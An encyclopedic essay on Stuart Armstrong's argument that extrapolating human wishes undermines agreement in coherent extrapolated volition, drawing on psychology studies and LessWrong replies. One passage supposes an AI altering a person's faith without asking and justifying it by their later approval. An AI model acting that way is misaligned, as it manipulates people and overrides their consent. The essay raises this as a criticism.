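# Stuart Armstrong's Argument That Coherence and Extrapolation Conflict in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

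## What coherent extrapolated volition asks an AI to work out

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a very powerful artificial intelligence should act on what humanity would want if people were better informed, wiser and closer to their own ideals, but only where those wishes agree. On 22 September 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a short post on the discussion site LessWrong. He argued that the two parts of the proposal conflict, because the further an AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to find agreement among them.

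Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), ten years before Armstrong's post. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay, which first circulated as "Collective Volition" (Foresight Institute, 2004), discusses the goal of a "Friendly" AI, his term for an AI that does something good with its power. He leaves aside the separate and harder problem of how to build one.

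Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write a list of moral principles, because they would lock in their own mistakes along with their convictions. His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Programmers would instead give the AI a question whose answer depends on what is in people's minds.

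### Volition and distance

Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but Yudkowsky would call B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knew and still gave him box A would be doing what Fred asked without helping him.

That case is easy because the Fred who knows about box B is almost the same person as the Fred who doesn't. It would be much harder to work out what a hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of computers, would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. He would need years of education before he could say anything useful, he would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and he might need to become smarter. Different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably write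 different AIs, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Still, some of his present wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with them.

An AI needs a definite procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, to get from the present Fred to his volition. The dynamic takes a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows, and produces an estimate of what Fred would want. It approximates the opinion Fred would have if someone inserted new knowledge into his mind, had him sit and think for a year, or let him grow up for another fifty years. Even a perfect model might not produce a single answer, so the AI works with a range of possible answers.

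Three quantities describe how well or badly an extrapolation has gone. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- **Spread** is the degree to which the volition is unpredictable or has several likely outcomes. If there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can find out will push that number towards zero or one, his volition about bananas has spread.
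- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in retrospect. At long distance he would find it blankly incomprehensible, which is different from finding it annoying or outrageous. His actual decision sits at zero.

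Armstrong writes "the more we extrapolate" without saying how to measure extrapolation. The closest thing to a measure in the 2004 essay is distance, but a lot of extrapolation need not mean a lot of distance. A person could learn many new facts and end up with a wish that their present self would accept at once. Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would consider a wish that emerged from such a change to be only a short distance away.

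### The clauses

Yudkowsky's definition, which he describes as poetic, has eight clauses. The first four specify changes to people, so that humanity's wish is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Two more keep only the results where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and the wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The remaining two give the people whose wishes are extrapolated control over the procedure.

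The diamond case illustrates "knew more." The case becomes complicated if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. More knowledge doesn't give a clear answer there, and Yudkowsky classes Fred's volition on the question as muddled.

The example for "thought faster" is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause also covers thinking better, with more neurons or more computing power. The harder the result is for the original person to understand, the greater the distance between them.

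The condition "were more the people we wished we were" can greatly change what the AI extrapolates. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If the AI extrapolates Fred with less hatred, he rejects the plan and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's medium-distance volition.

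Yudkowsky notes that this third clause can make a volition either more or less predictable. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into a vast number of later decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Armstrong bases his argument on this clause because he expects people's distant ideals to differ far more than their everyday conduct does.

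The clause "had grown up farther together" asks the AI to model how people influence one another, as well as it can, rather than extrapolate each person as though they made their decisions alone. Yudkowsky says this will bring the extrapolation closer to reality and capture the social forces that make people nicer. Armstrong reads the clause as an attempt to mesh people's divergent ideals, and thinks it only obscures how hard this is. Yudkowsky doesn't list producing agreement among his reasons for the clause, though people who have spent longer together might well come to agree more.

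The two selecting clauses, convergence and coherence, deal with different failures. Convergence concerns how widely humanity's possible courses spread. Where the course depends on decisions that people have not yet made and that the AI cannot predict, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Coherence concerns whether different people want compatible things, and this is the part Armstrong thinks extrapolation damages. It is not decided by majority vote, since Yudkowsky allows that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

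The second-to-last clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", means the AI determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out his volition. The last clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

### Agreement among people already extrapolated

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky defines coherence more fully as strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

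The AI extrapolates people's wishes first, then looks for agreement among the extrapolated wishes rather than the present ones. Armstrong suggests reversing this order. Some of the combining already happens during the extrapolation, because under the clause about growing up together, people influence one another before the AI compares their wishes.

Another complication is that the AI is estimating the volition of a population. Yudkowsky describes modelling individual minds and their interactions to define what the AI should approximate, but he allows the AI to use a coarser method. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree on some proposition while having little idea whether any particular person would. Spread in individual extrapolations therefore does not necessarily prevent coherence in the aggregate.

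Where the extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and not interfere with the choice of toppings. As Yudkowsky put it in a remark preserved on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, "coherent" is thus an instruction about which parts of a volition to act on, and it does not guarantee that the parts will fit together.

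If people's extrapolated wishes hardly agree on anything, Yudkowsky would not let the AI force an answer, but he would not object to a small search. The AI could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere without running into vetoes from their long-distance selves. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation, which he does not specify. If that failed too, it should conclude that humankind does not want anything in the relevant sense, and stop. The first step of this search relies on extrapolating further until agreement appears, but Armstrong claims that extrapolating further tends to make agreement disappear.

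### How much agreement the AI needs before it acts

Yudkowsky used "influence" to mean whatever the AI does to serve goals on which extrapolated volitions cohere, and he made the required agreement depend on the kind of action. Preventing a narrow set of futures takes relatively little consensus. The narrower that set is, the less consensus is needed, and the more distant the future selves whose warnings can count. Steering humanity into a narrow set of futures takes a great deal of consensus, and more as the set gets narrower. Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a "do this" more quickly than a "don't do that".

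He gives the example of an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone now could follow. That may be a poor reason to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Under these rules, as agreement fell, the AI would lose its authority to pursue positive goals well before it lost its authority to prevent disasters. If spread and muddle grew too great even for preventing disasters, a young Friendly AI would leave the problem pending rather than guess, and would call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

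Two days after writing this part of the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had been conflating two purposes: describing a good world to live in under CEV, and specifying an initial dynamic. The initial dynamic is the first procedure the AI runs to find out what people want, and it may then replace itself. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the first purpose, and said that they might appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not obstruct it. He worried that if every change to the procedure needed a compromise among all parties, the programmers' first attempt would be very hard to escape, since people can hardly use compromise to remove the rule that requires it. He thought a strong enough win should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He left the earlier text in place to show that he was still working the matter out, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether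 in 2005. A reply to Armstrong that points to the low bar for vetoes therefore relies on rules that Yudkowsky had already made optional.

The same change narrows what people have to agree about. As an initial dynamic, CEV does not have to produce a finished plan for the universe. Once the AI has approximated humanity's volition, that volition can choose a different AI, a legislature, a constitution, or something else. In a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky framed the question as what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and said the decision might be to run some code other than a Friendly AI.

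This is also why he began with a collective procedure instead of giving each person an AI that followed their own volition. He argued that a collective can decide to break up into individuals, whereas separate individual procedures would have no way to redesign the rules that connect them, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try. The drawback is that the first step requires some agreement across the whole population. People could disagree about almost every feature of an ideal world and still meet this requirement, provided that their extrapolated selves agreed on how to decide what comes next.

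## The argument: people agree on daily life and disagree on ideal worlds

Armstrong wrote the post as a thought that had only just struck him, in seven short paragraphs, and he did not number his steps. In order, the argument of *CEV* runs like this:

1. CEV might work partly because human minds are close together, compared with all the minds that could exist.
2. They are close together in everyday conduct but far apart in what people would want for the whole world.
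3. Extrapolation draws on those distant ideals, above all when the AI asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were".
4. So the more the AI extrapolates, the harder coherence becomes.

Armstrong calls the range of possible minds "mindspace". If humans occupy only a small corner of it, an AI that looks for wishes everyone shares might find them. The argument depends on whether that corner stays small when people think about the universe rather than their daily lives.

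### Three levels of choice

Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of wellbeing across all lives. He asks how well we could predict their choices from their ideologies at three levels.

Ideology reveals very little about how someone behaves in everyday life. Any of the four could be rude, polite, arrogant or compassionate, and their moral systems seem to require almost the same personal conduct. Ideology is much more informative at the next level, which covers how they vote, which charities they support, and what they would do with wealth or office. If a Marxist gave money to a Conservative party, Armstrong says, people would want an explanation and would start to question whether the person was a Marxist. At the top level, each of the four has complete power to redesign the universe. Armstrong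 expects ideology to matter most here and temperament to matter far less, because neither reality nor other people have moderated these ideals. In almost every case, he writes, one person's paradise would be "literal hell for the others (and quite possibly for themselves)".

Armstrong summarises this by saying that human mindspace is much narrower in near mode than in far mode. Near mode is thinking about concrete, close matters, and far mode is thinking about abstract, distant ones. The economist Robin Hanson popularised both terms on his blog. In *Beware Far Values* he argues that people in far mode give basic values too much weight and practical constraints too little. They form opinions on national policy from simple associations with a value such as freedom, although a policy involves at least as many relevant details as deciding when to leave work. But Hanson thinks things go most wrong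 where people share a value, such as medicine or military defence, and so end up with far too much of it. On his account, far mode strengthens whatever values people already have, which would increase disagreement only where those values differ.

Armstrong's three levels measure how well ideology predicts a person's choices, but his conclusion requires agreement at the everyday level about how people *ought* to treat one another. A group can vary a great deal in ways that ideology doesn't predict, and his own examples of everyday conduct range from compassion to arrogance. To support the claim of agreement, he observes that rival moral systems prescribe nearly the same personal conduct. He adds that this makes him see many of these systems as formal justifications of what people find moral anyway. This somewhat weakens his argument, because if people built their ideologies on a shared moral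 sense, a procedure that looks for what they most deeply want might find the shared part.

The four ideologues are also unusual. *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding* (Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman, 2010) describes a long dispute over whether most people have an ideology at all, since their opinions on particular policies fluctuate and rarely seem to follow from central principles. Someone with no ideal world in mind would probably add muddle to the extrapolation, which reduces coherence less than a firm opposing wish does.

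### From ideals to extrapolation

Armstrong gives the third step one sentence, saying that far-mode thinking will dominate the clause about ideal selves. A person's ideal self is abstract and distant, but a wish about one's own character differs from a plan for the universe. The Marxist and the libertarian could both hope, like Yudkowsky's Fred, to become someone who hates nobody. Armstrong's claim is most plausible for people whose ideal self would serve their cause better, such as a fundamentalist who wishes his faith were purer or a utilitarian who wishes she cared less about her own family. If the AI extrapolated those two in the direction they would choose, it would remove the everyday attachments that moderate them.

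It is also unclear how far such ideals reflect what people want. In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, Hanson discusses an experiment in which volunteers who had just been thinking abstractly were more likely to say they would act on their values, for instance by going out of their way to recycle a phone battery. Volunteers who got no prompt answered like those who had been thinking concretely. Hanson infers that people are usually in near mode, which they use for doing things, and that far mode is more for talking and managing their image. If he is right, then under the clause, the AI would be guided by wishes that people like to profess.

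Armstrong doesn't explain why having people grow up farther together would only obscure the difficulty. Presumably it is because people could grow up together in many different ways. A fundamentalist and a libertarian who spent a simulated century in the same town might end up agreeing, but what they agreed on would depend on who else lived there, who was persuasive and what the town rewarded. Somebody has to choose among these possible histories, or give the AI a rule for choosing, and the fundamentalist and the libertarian would probably disagree about that too.

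### A numerical example

A calculation, which is not Armstrong's, shows what his conclusion depends on. Suppose two people judge every option by its everyday decency and by how well it fits an ideological blueprint for society. Both give decency a weight of 10. One gives the blueprint a weight of 1, and the other, who opposes it, gives it a weight of −1.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists of weights point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. For (10, 1) and (10, −1) it is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, so these two people agree about nearly everything. Suppose extrapolation then multiplies the weight on the blueprint and leaves the weight on decency unchanged.

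| Blueprint weight multiplied by | Resulting weights | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) | 0.995 |
| 1 | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| 10 | (10, 10) and (10, −10) | 0 |
| 30 | (10, 30) and (10, −30) | −0.8 |

Armstrong is right about these two people if extrapolation enlarges the ideological part of their values relative to the rest, and wrong if it shrinks that part. Extrapolation might also change whether they support the blueprint. Suppose the opponent learned enough to support it with a weight of 0.5, and the AI then multiplied both people's blueprint weights by 10. Their weights would be (10, 10) and (10, 5), with a similarity of 0.95, even though ideology would matter far more to both of them.

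The same loss of agreement can happen without any change in people's values. If options vary independently and equally on the two scales, the cosine is also the correlation between the two people's ratings. If the same people, with the same weights, instead choose between whole societies that differ ten times as much in ideology as in decency, the correlation is zero.

Armstrong's three levels describe this second kind of change, from small choices to vast ones. An AI with power over the universe would face the vast choices even if it followed people's present wishes without extrapolating them. The levels therefore help explain why people rarely agree on choices that large. His claim that extrapolation reduces agreement further depends mainly on the clause about ideal selves.

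### Whether nearness or constraint keeps people alike

One commenter drew a different lesson from the four ideologues, which was that people are alike when reality constrains them and differ when they can indulge in "flights of fantasy". The cause of the agreement affects whether an AI could preserve it. If people agree on daily matters because they think about them concretely, the AI might keep the agreement by having them think just as concretely about everything else. But if they agree because reality leaves them few options, a sufficiently powerful AI would remove the reason for their agreement by giving them more options.

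Armstrong accepted the point, but thought the constraint was mainly social reality, which "gives you convergence for cheap". People have to get on with neighbours, colleagues and customers, who can punish rudeness whatever a person's ideology. A commenter replied that this makes behaviour converge, but not necessarily values. Society can enforce behaviour immediately, but it has much less control over values, which converge slowly.

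This is a serious problem for CEV, and it arises earlier than the one Armstrong describes. If the Marxist and the libertarian are polite only because other people would punish rudeness, the shared weight of 10 in the example measures social pressure. Without that pressure, the weight might fall to 1, and the similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, though neither person has become more ideological. Even a modest extrapolation could have this effect if it kept only what people want for its own sake. But everyday decency probably doesn't come entirely from social pressure. People are kind to strangers they will never meet again, and even on the commenter's account, values converge given time.

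### Evidence from psychology

The distinction between near and far mode comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). According to the theory, people think about something more abstractly the further away it is in time or space, the more socially distant it is, or the less likely it is. In an example from Ledgerwood and colleagues, someone can think of recycling a can abstractly, as protecting the environment, or concretely, as walking across the lunchroom to the bin.

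In *When values matter*, Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009) tested whether people's values predict their plans better for the distant future than for the near future. In one of their four experiments, participants rated 56 values, such as loyalty and ambition, as guiding principles in their lives. They also rated how likely they were to do 30 things that express such values, either next week or next year. The average correlation between values and intentions was 0.40 for next year and 0.25 for next week, so values accounted for about 16% of the variation in distant plans and about 6% in near ones. In another experiment, participants said how much time they would give to help a graduate student with her research. How much they valued benevolence predicted the time they offered for a few months later, but not for a few days later. For the near date, the time they offered depended on whether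 the sessions were in the early morning or the afternoon.

This fits Armstrong's view that ideals count for more at a distance, although the rise is modest. But it concerns how well each person's plans match their own values, and Armstrong needs people's plans to differ more from *one another*. The correlation could rise while the range of plans stayed the same or narrowed. In some experiments, distance moved people in the same direction. Swedish students said they were more willing to donate money or blood, or to sign a petition, when they imagined an emergency 30 years ahead than when they imagined it today. Israeli participants judged harmless but offensive acts, such as a woman cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags, more harshly when they imagined them happening next year instead of tomorrow. The judgement result may not be reliable. Žeželj and Jokić repeated that line of experiments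 in 2014 and found no systematic effect of distance in time, according to FORRT's *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Ledgerwood and colleagues also ran experiments that bear on the exchange about social reality. Participants expected to discuss a policy of assumed consent for organ donation with a stranger, who had apparently jotted down a view for or against it. They then gave their own opinions on a form they knew the stranger would not see. Their opinions shifted towards the stranger's if the policy was due to start in a week, but the stranger's view made no difference if it was due to start in a year.

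A later experiment on universal healthcare used a word task to get participants thinking concretely or abstractly. Among those thinking concretely, the stranger's view accounted for 25% of the variation in how they said they would vote, while their own support for the political status quo, reported weeks earlier, accounted for 3%. Among those thinking abstractly, the stranger's view accounted for 1% and their own support for the status quo for 17%.

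Social influence therefore changed private opinions as well as outward behaviour. But participants moved towards whichever view the stranger held, so this kind of influence could make a single community more uniform without bringing separate communities closer together. An opinion that a stranger's note can shift is also hardly the kind of value CEV requires.

Later work has cast doubt on the proposed explanation for these results, that distance makes people think more abstractly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 11,775 participants across 78 laboratories. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each action. For locking a door, the choice was between putting a key in the lock and securing the house. Liberman and Trope had found in 1998 that people chose the abstract description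 more often for actions set next year than for actions set tomorrow, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. In the new study the difference was 0.08 standard deviations, or about a third of an extra abstract answer per person, out of 19.

The effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the wrong direction, which disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the abstract answers sounding more positive. Participants rated a year away as much more distant than tomorrow, so the problem was not that a year failed to seem far away.

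The findings of Calderon and colleagues undermine the usual explanation of the correlations that Eyal and colleagues reported. Calderon and colleagues did not test the correlations themselves, because they did not examine whether distance changes people's plans. Armstrong's second premise doesn't depend on the theory, and could be true simply because ideologies include many views about how to run a society and few about how to treat a waiter.

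Another set of experiments concerns whether thinking harder about a policy makes people more moderate, which in the numerical example would mean multiplying the blueprint weight by less than 1. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) recruited 198 Americans online and asked them about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant then explained how two of the policies work. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who had stated their positions beforehand, the average distance from the neutral midpoint, which could range from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, with 112 people, explaining how a policy works again moderated positions, while listing reasons for a position had no effect.

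Other researchers have failed to reproduce the moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and a third experiment, about donations to advocacy groups, with 343. Participants again felt that they understood less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also failed to reproduce the moderation.

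Neither the original result nor the failures reveal much about idealised people. Participants who tried to explain a flat tax learned nothing about flat taxes and only noticed how little they knew. CEV would give people the missing knowledge and years to absorb it. The studies of distance have a similar limit. Their participants, mostly of student age, imagine next year, but doing so makes them no wiser or kinder. No laboratory can recruit the Marxist and the libertarian as they would be after extrapolation, so these experiments cannot settle whether their ideologies would matter more or less to them by then.

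## Replies: whether extrapolation drives people apart, and whether that matters

Since no experiment can show what extrapolated people would want, whether they would grow apart depends largely on how the AI would extrapolate them. Some of Armstrong's critics thought that a sensible procedure wouldn't drive people apart, while others thought that CEV could still work if it did.

### Judging concrete scenarios

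The most direct reply in the thread under *CEV* appears to be Yudkowsky's own, since the commenter speaks of what "we do" in the procedure and answers a question about the original plan as the person who made it. He says that one of the AI's earliest steps is to load its model of the world into the person's decision-making, so that the person expects whatever the AI expects from any action or strategy. A Christian fundamentalist, for example, would anticipate what would happen under each option and choose. The AI would not tell him that God doesn't exist and then model him screaming at it. The commenter's first thought was that this step would mostly eliminate far mode, except where it applied to "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios".

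If this reply works, Armstrong loses his reason for thinking that distant ideals will dominate the extrapolation. He expects those ideals to diverge because reality never tempers them, but accurate expectations would temper them. A Marxist who foresaw ordinary life in his planned economy would judge that life rather than the idea of it, and a libertarian would do the same with his own ideal society.

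But some of the ideologues' disagreements don't show up in any concrete scene. A total utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, and an afternoon in a universe of a trillion happy people looks just like an afternoon in a universe of two trillion. The AI would have to either accept her concern for numbers as an abstract principle or ignore it, which would change her values a great deal. Concrete thinking also has its own distortions. In the healthcare experiment above, the people thinking concretely were the ones who followed a stranger's opinion.

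The reply also fits badly with Yudkowsky's case of Fred, who plans to kill Steve. Fred's volition excludes the killing partly because he holds the principle that hatred never justifies killing. That principle is as abstract as the Marxist's beliefs, and Fred may feel only hatred when he pictures Steve in front of him.

Armstrong asked whether this had always been the plan or was a new fix. The commenter admitted he hadn't spelled out the issue at the time and was still unsure how to balance what people decide in words against their urges.

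The discussion then turned to heroin addicts. One participant, probably Armstrong, suggested looking for features of the craving that would justify removing it, such as whether earlier versions of the addict would have wanted it gone, or whether the addict would be glad in retrospect if it were removed and very little else changed. He also thought heroin was a clear case of a desire that protects itself and is out of proportion to the good it does. He conceded that there was no sharp line between heroin and, say, sex, but preferred this approach to going "too meta" and hoping that the system would make the distinction itself.

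These tests rely on the judgment of people close to the present addict, so they need little extrapolation. But the test of retrospective approval would apply to much more than addiction. A fundamentalist who lost his faith might be glad of it afterwards, and so might an atheist who came to believe. The AI could make either change without asking, then justify it by the person's later approval.

### Disagreements that rest on mistakes

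Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that extrapolation would often bring people together. Some people disagree because they have guessed differently about simple facts, so "knew more" should increase coherence. Others disagree because they have solved a problem badly, and "thought faster" should help them. He also expected wishes based on hatred to cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, and wishes based on love to add up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so he compared their wishes to photons in a laser, which reinforce one another. Armstrong doesn't discuss how more knowledge or faster thought would affect agreement.

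The comparison with a laser is too optimistic, because people who love everyone may still want different things for them. A fundamentalist may want everyone saved, while a libertarian may want everyone left alone.

One commenter on *CEV* mocked this whole line of thought by joking that people only disagree with the commenter's ideology because they had abusive childhoods, haven't internalised the necessary maths, or haven't checked their premises, so in the CEV "they'll of course get over those things". All of Armstrong's ideologues could make this argument seriously.

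Yudkowsky was aware of this and used it in a thought experiment. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and proposes that they follow it themselves. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never agree. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his wishes and to include the whole world. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, far enough for everyone to see "the light of Islam". Yudkowsky would accept the same procedure, though he doesn't expect it to lead everyone to Islam. He would rather the programmers didn't see the outcome in advance, in case they found that everyone became an atheist and were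 tempted to interfere.

This gives rivals a reason not to fight over the first AI, as Yudkowsky intended. It is not evidence that people would converge, because the two sides accept the procedure based on incompatible predictions.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, accepts that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But the essay warns against reading much into people's current agreement. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart.

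For example, people who think wellbeing consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what you want both value good health, but with enough technology, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody has many preferences left to satisfy. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. This divergence supports Armstrong's conclusion without relying on the clause about ideal selves, and correcting people's factual errors wouldn't remove the problem.

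Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, so how far people drift apart depends heavily on whether they reflect together. If two people each take 10,000 equal steps in independent random directions, they will typically finish about 140 steps apart. If conversation closes a tenth of the gap between them before every step, they will stay about three steps apart, however long they walk. Armstrong said the phrase "had grown up farther together" obscures the difficulty, but these figures, though only an illustration, show that growing up together could also reduce the divergence. It wouldn't make the destination any less arbitrary, because the pair would still be wandering at random.

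The essay also sets a higher standard for agreement than CEV does. It argues that people probably wouldn't agree closely enough to produce a future with most of the value it could have. But they could fall far short of that standard and still agree on what to do next.

Yudkowsky offered the clause about ideal selves as another reason to expect wishes to cohere, because some disagreements come from impulses that would matter less if people were more as they wished to be. Hatred like Fred's is a likely example. But he also thought the clause could increase or reduce a person's spread and might add considerable distance. Neither spread nor distance measures how much people differ from one another, which is Armstrong's concern. Reducing spread could even reduce coherence. If a half-hearted Marxist wished to be more principled, extrapolation might make him a resolute one, whose opposition would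 count for more than it did when it was muddled.

### Bargains between people who still disagree

Another commenter on *CEV* thought that a large mindspace was not a problem in itself, because people could compromise on a joint utility function, a single scoring of outcomes for everyone to pursue, instead of trying to conquer one another. The commenter added that cooperation seemed to have increased through history, and that if this continued, agreement would be easier after extrapolation than before it. Armstrong answered that a large mindspace had to be a problem at some level, since a small one would make CEV easier. He said CEV was "an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends", though a good algorithm might use such trends. The commenter replied that "if we knew more" sounded very much like the continuation of a trend.

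Armstrong has the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone has to write the bargaining into the algorithm, including what happens to a person who refuses every deal. Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that the trend towards similar values would last. Countries may have converged to trade more easily and avoid war, or because liberal societies did better economically after industrialisation. Both pressures could disappear in a world where human labour has no economic value.

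Even so, Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a very good future. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. If there were a hundred galaxies, the majority would get all it wanted and the utilitarians would get 99% of what they wanted. The deal fails when both sides want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, because each side can then gain only what the other loses. Threats are another danger, since someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does.

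Armstrong's ideologues might find it hard to agree even on dividing up space, because that deal suits people who mind only what happens in their own part. A fundamentalist who thinks nobody anywhere should sin would still object to the libertarian's galaxies, and the utilitarian would object to any galaxy the others left half empty.

### Acting only where people agree

Another complaint in the thread was that "coherent" implies that human preferences are coherent, when they plainly aren't. Yudkowsky used the word only to specify which wishes the AI should act on. So if Armstrong is right, the AI should end up doing less, and how much is lost depends on how much agreement is left.

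Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own futures. He expected wishes to converge more reliably the more obvious the need was, and Arbital's example is the wish not to be turned into paperclips. Forethought imagines two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with ending easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty, and diverge only much further down. An AI that made only the shared improvements would still have done an enormous amount by present standards.

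The shared list could also be short. One of the facts of life Yudkowsky would most like to change is that people age, weaken and die. Many people would agree with him, but others think that death gives life its meaning. Because he wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, their objection could keep this change off the list. Standing aside would not make the AI neutral either, because if it took no position on who gets the galaxies, the people with the fastest ships would probably decide.

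Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because they would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV and refused to rule it out in the code, since the programmers would then be choosing the answer themselves. They could still switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to review the outcome beforehand and decide whether to proceed.

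### A separate CEV for each community

If humanity as a whole agrees on too little, smaller groups might agree on more. One commenter on *CEV* proposed that the AI carry out a separate CEV for each community. The commenter later developed this into "Constrained Universal Altruism", in which the AI would give each group a share of its resources and use that share for whatever the group's present and extrapolated wishes have in common.

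The objection in the thread was that the islands might be a bad idea, and the design would have fixed them in place permanently, even if some piece of knowledge would make the design's author "flee in horror". Yudkowsky had raised the same objection to individual procedures in 2004, when he called the move from collective to individual "a one-way hatch". His hard case was infants, because a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that points towards becoming an adult. An AI that followed only the infant's own wishes might therefore produce a kind of super-infant. A procedure based on communities would leave the matter to the parents' group. But the rules for leaving a group would determine what happens to a fundamentalist's daughter who would rather live among libertarians, and the programmers would have to get those rules right at the start.

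The commenter replied that this worry applies to any engineering choice made without complete knowledge. This is a fair point, and a single CEV has a matching weakness, since it could split into communities only if extrapolated humanity agreed.

### Whether people could live with one another's futures

In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the question again there in a different form. His post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), asked what a single bad man would do with the universe after extrapolation. He imagined Putin with no need to defend his hold on Russia, free to make himself wiser and able to learn any fact he liked. Habryka allowed that humans might "radically diverge" as they reflect, but he guessed that the vast majority, bad actors included, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in specifically human ways. He argued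 that much of what dictators do, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, is what anyone must do to stay a dictator. He judged the outcome by a low standard, comparing it with an empty universe or with what a random animal or a current chatbot would want after the same process.

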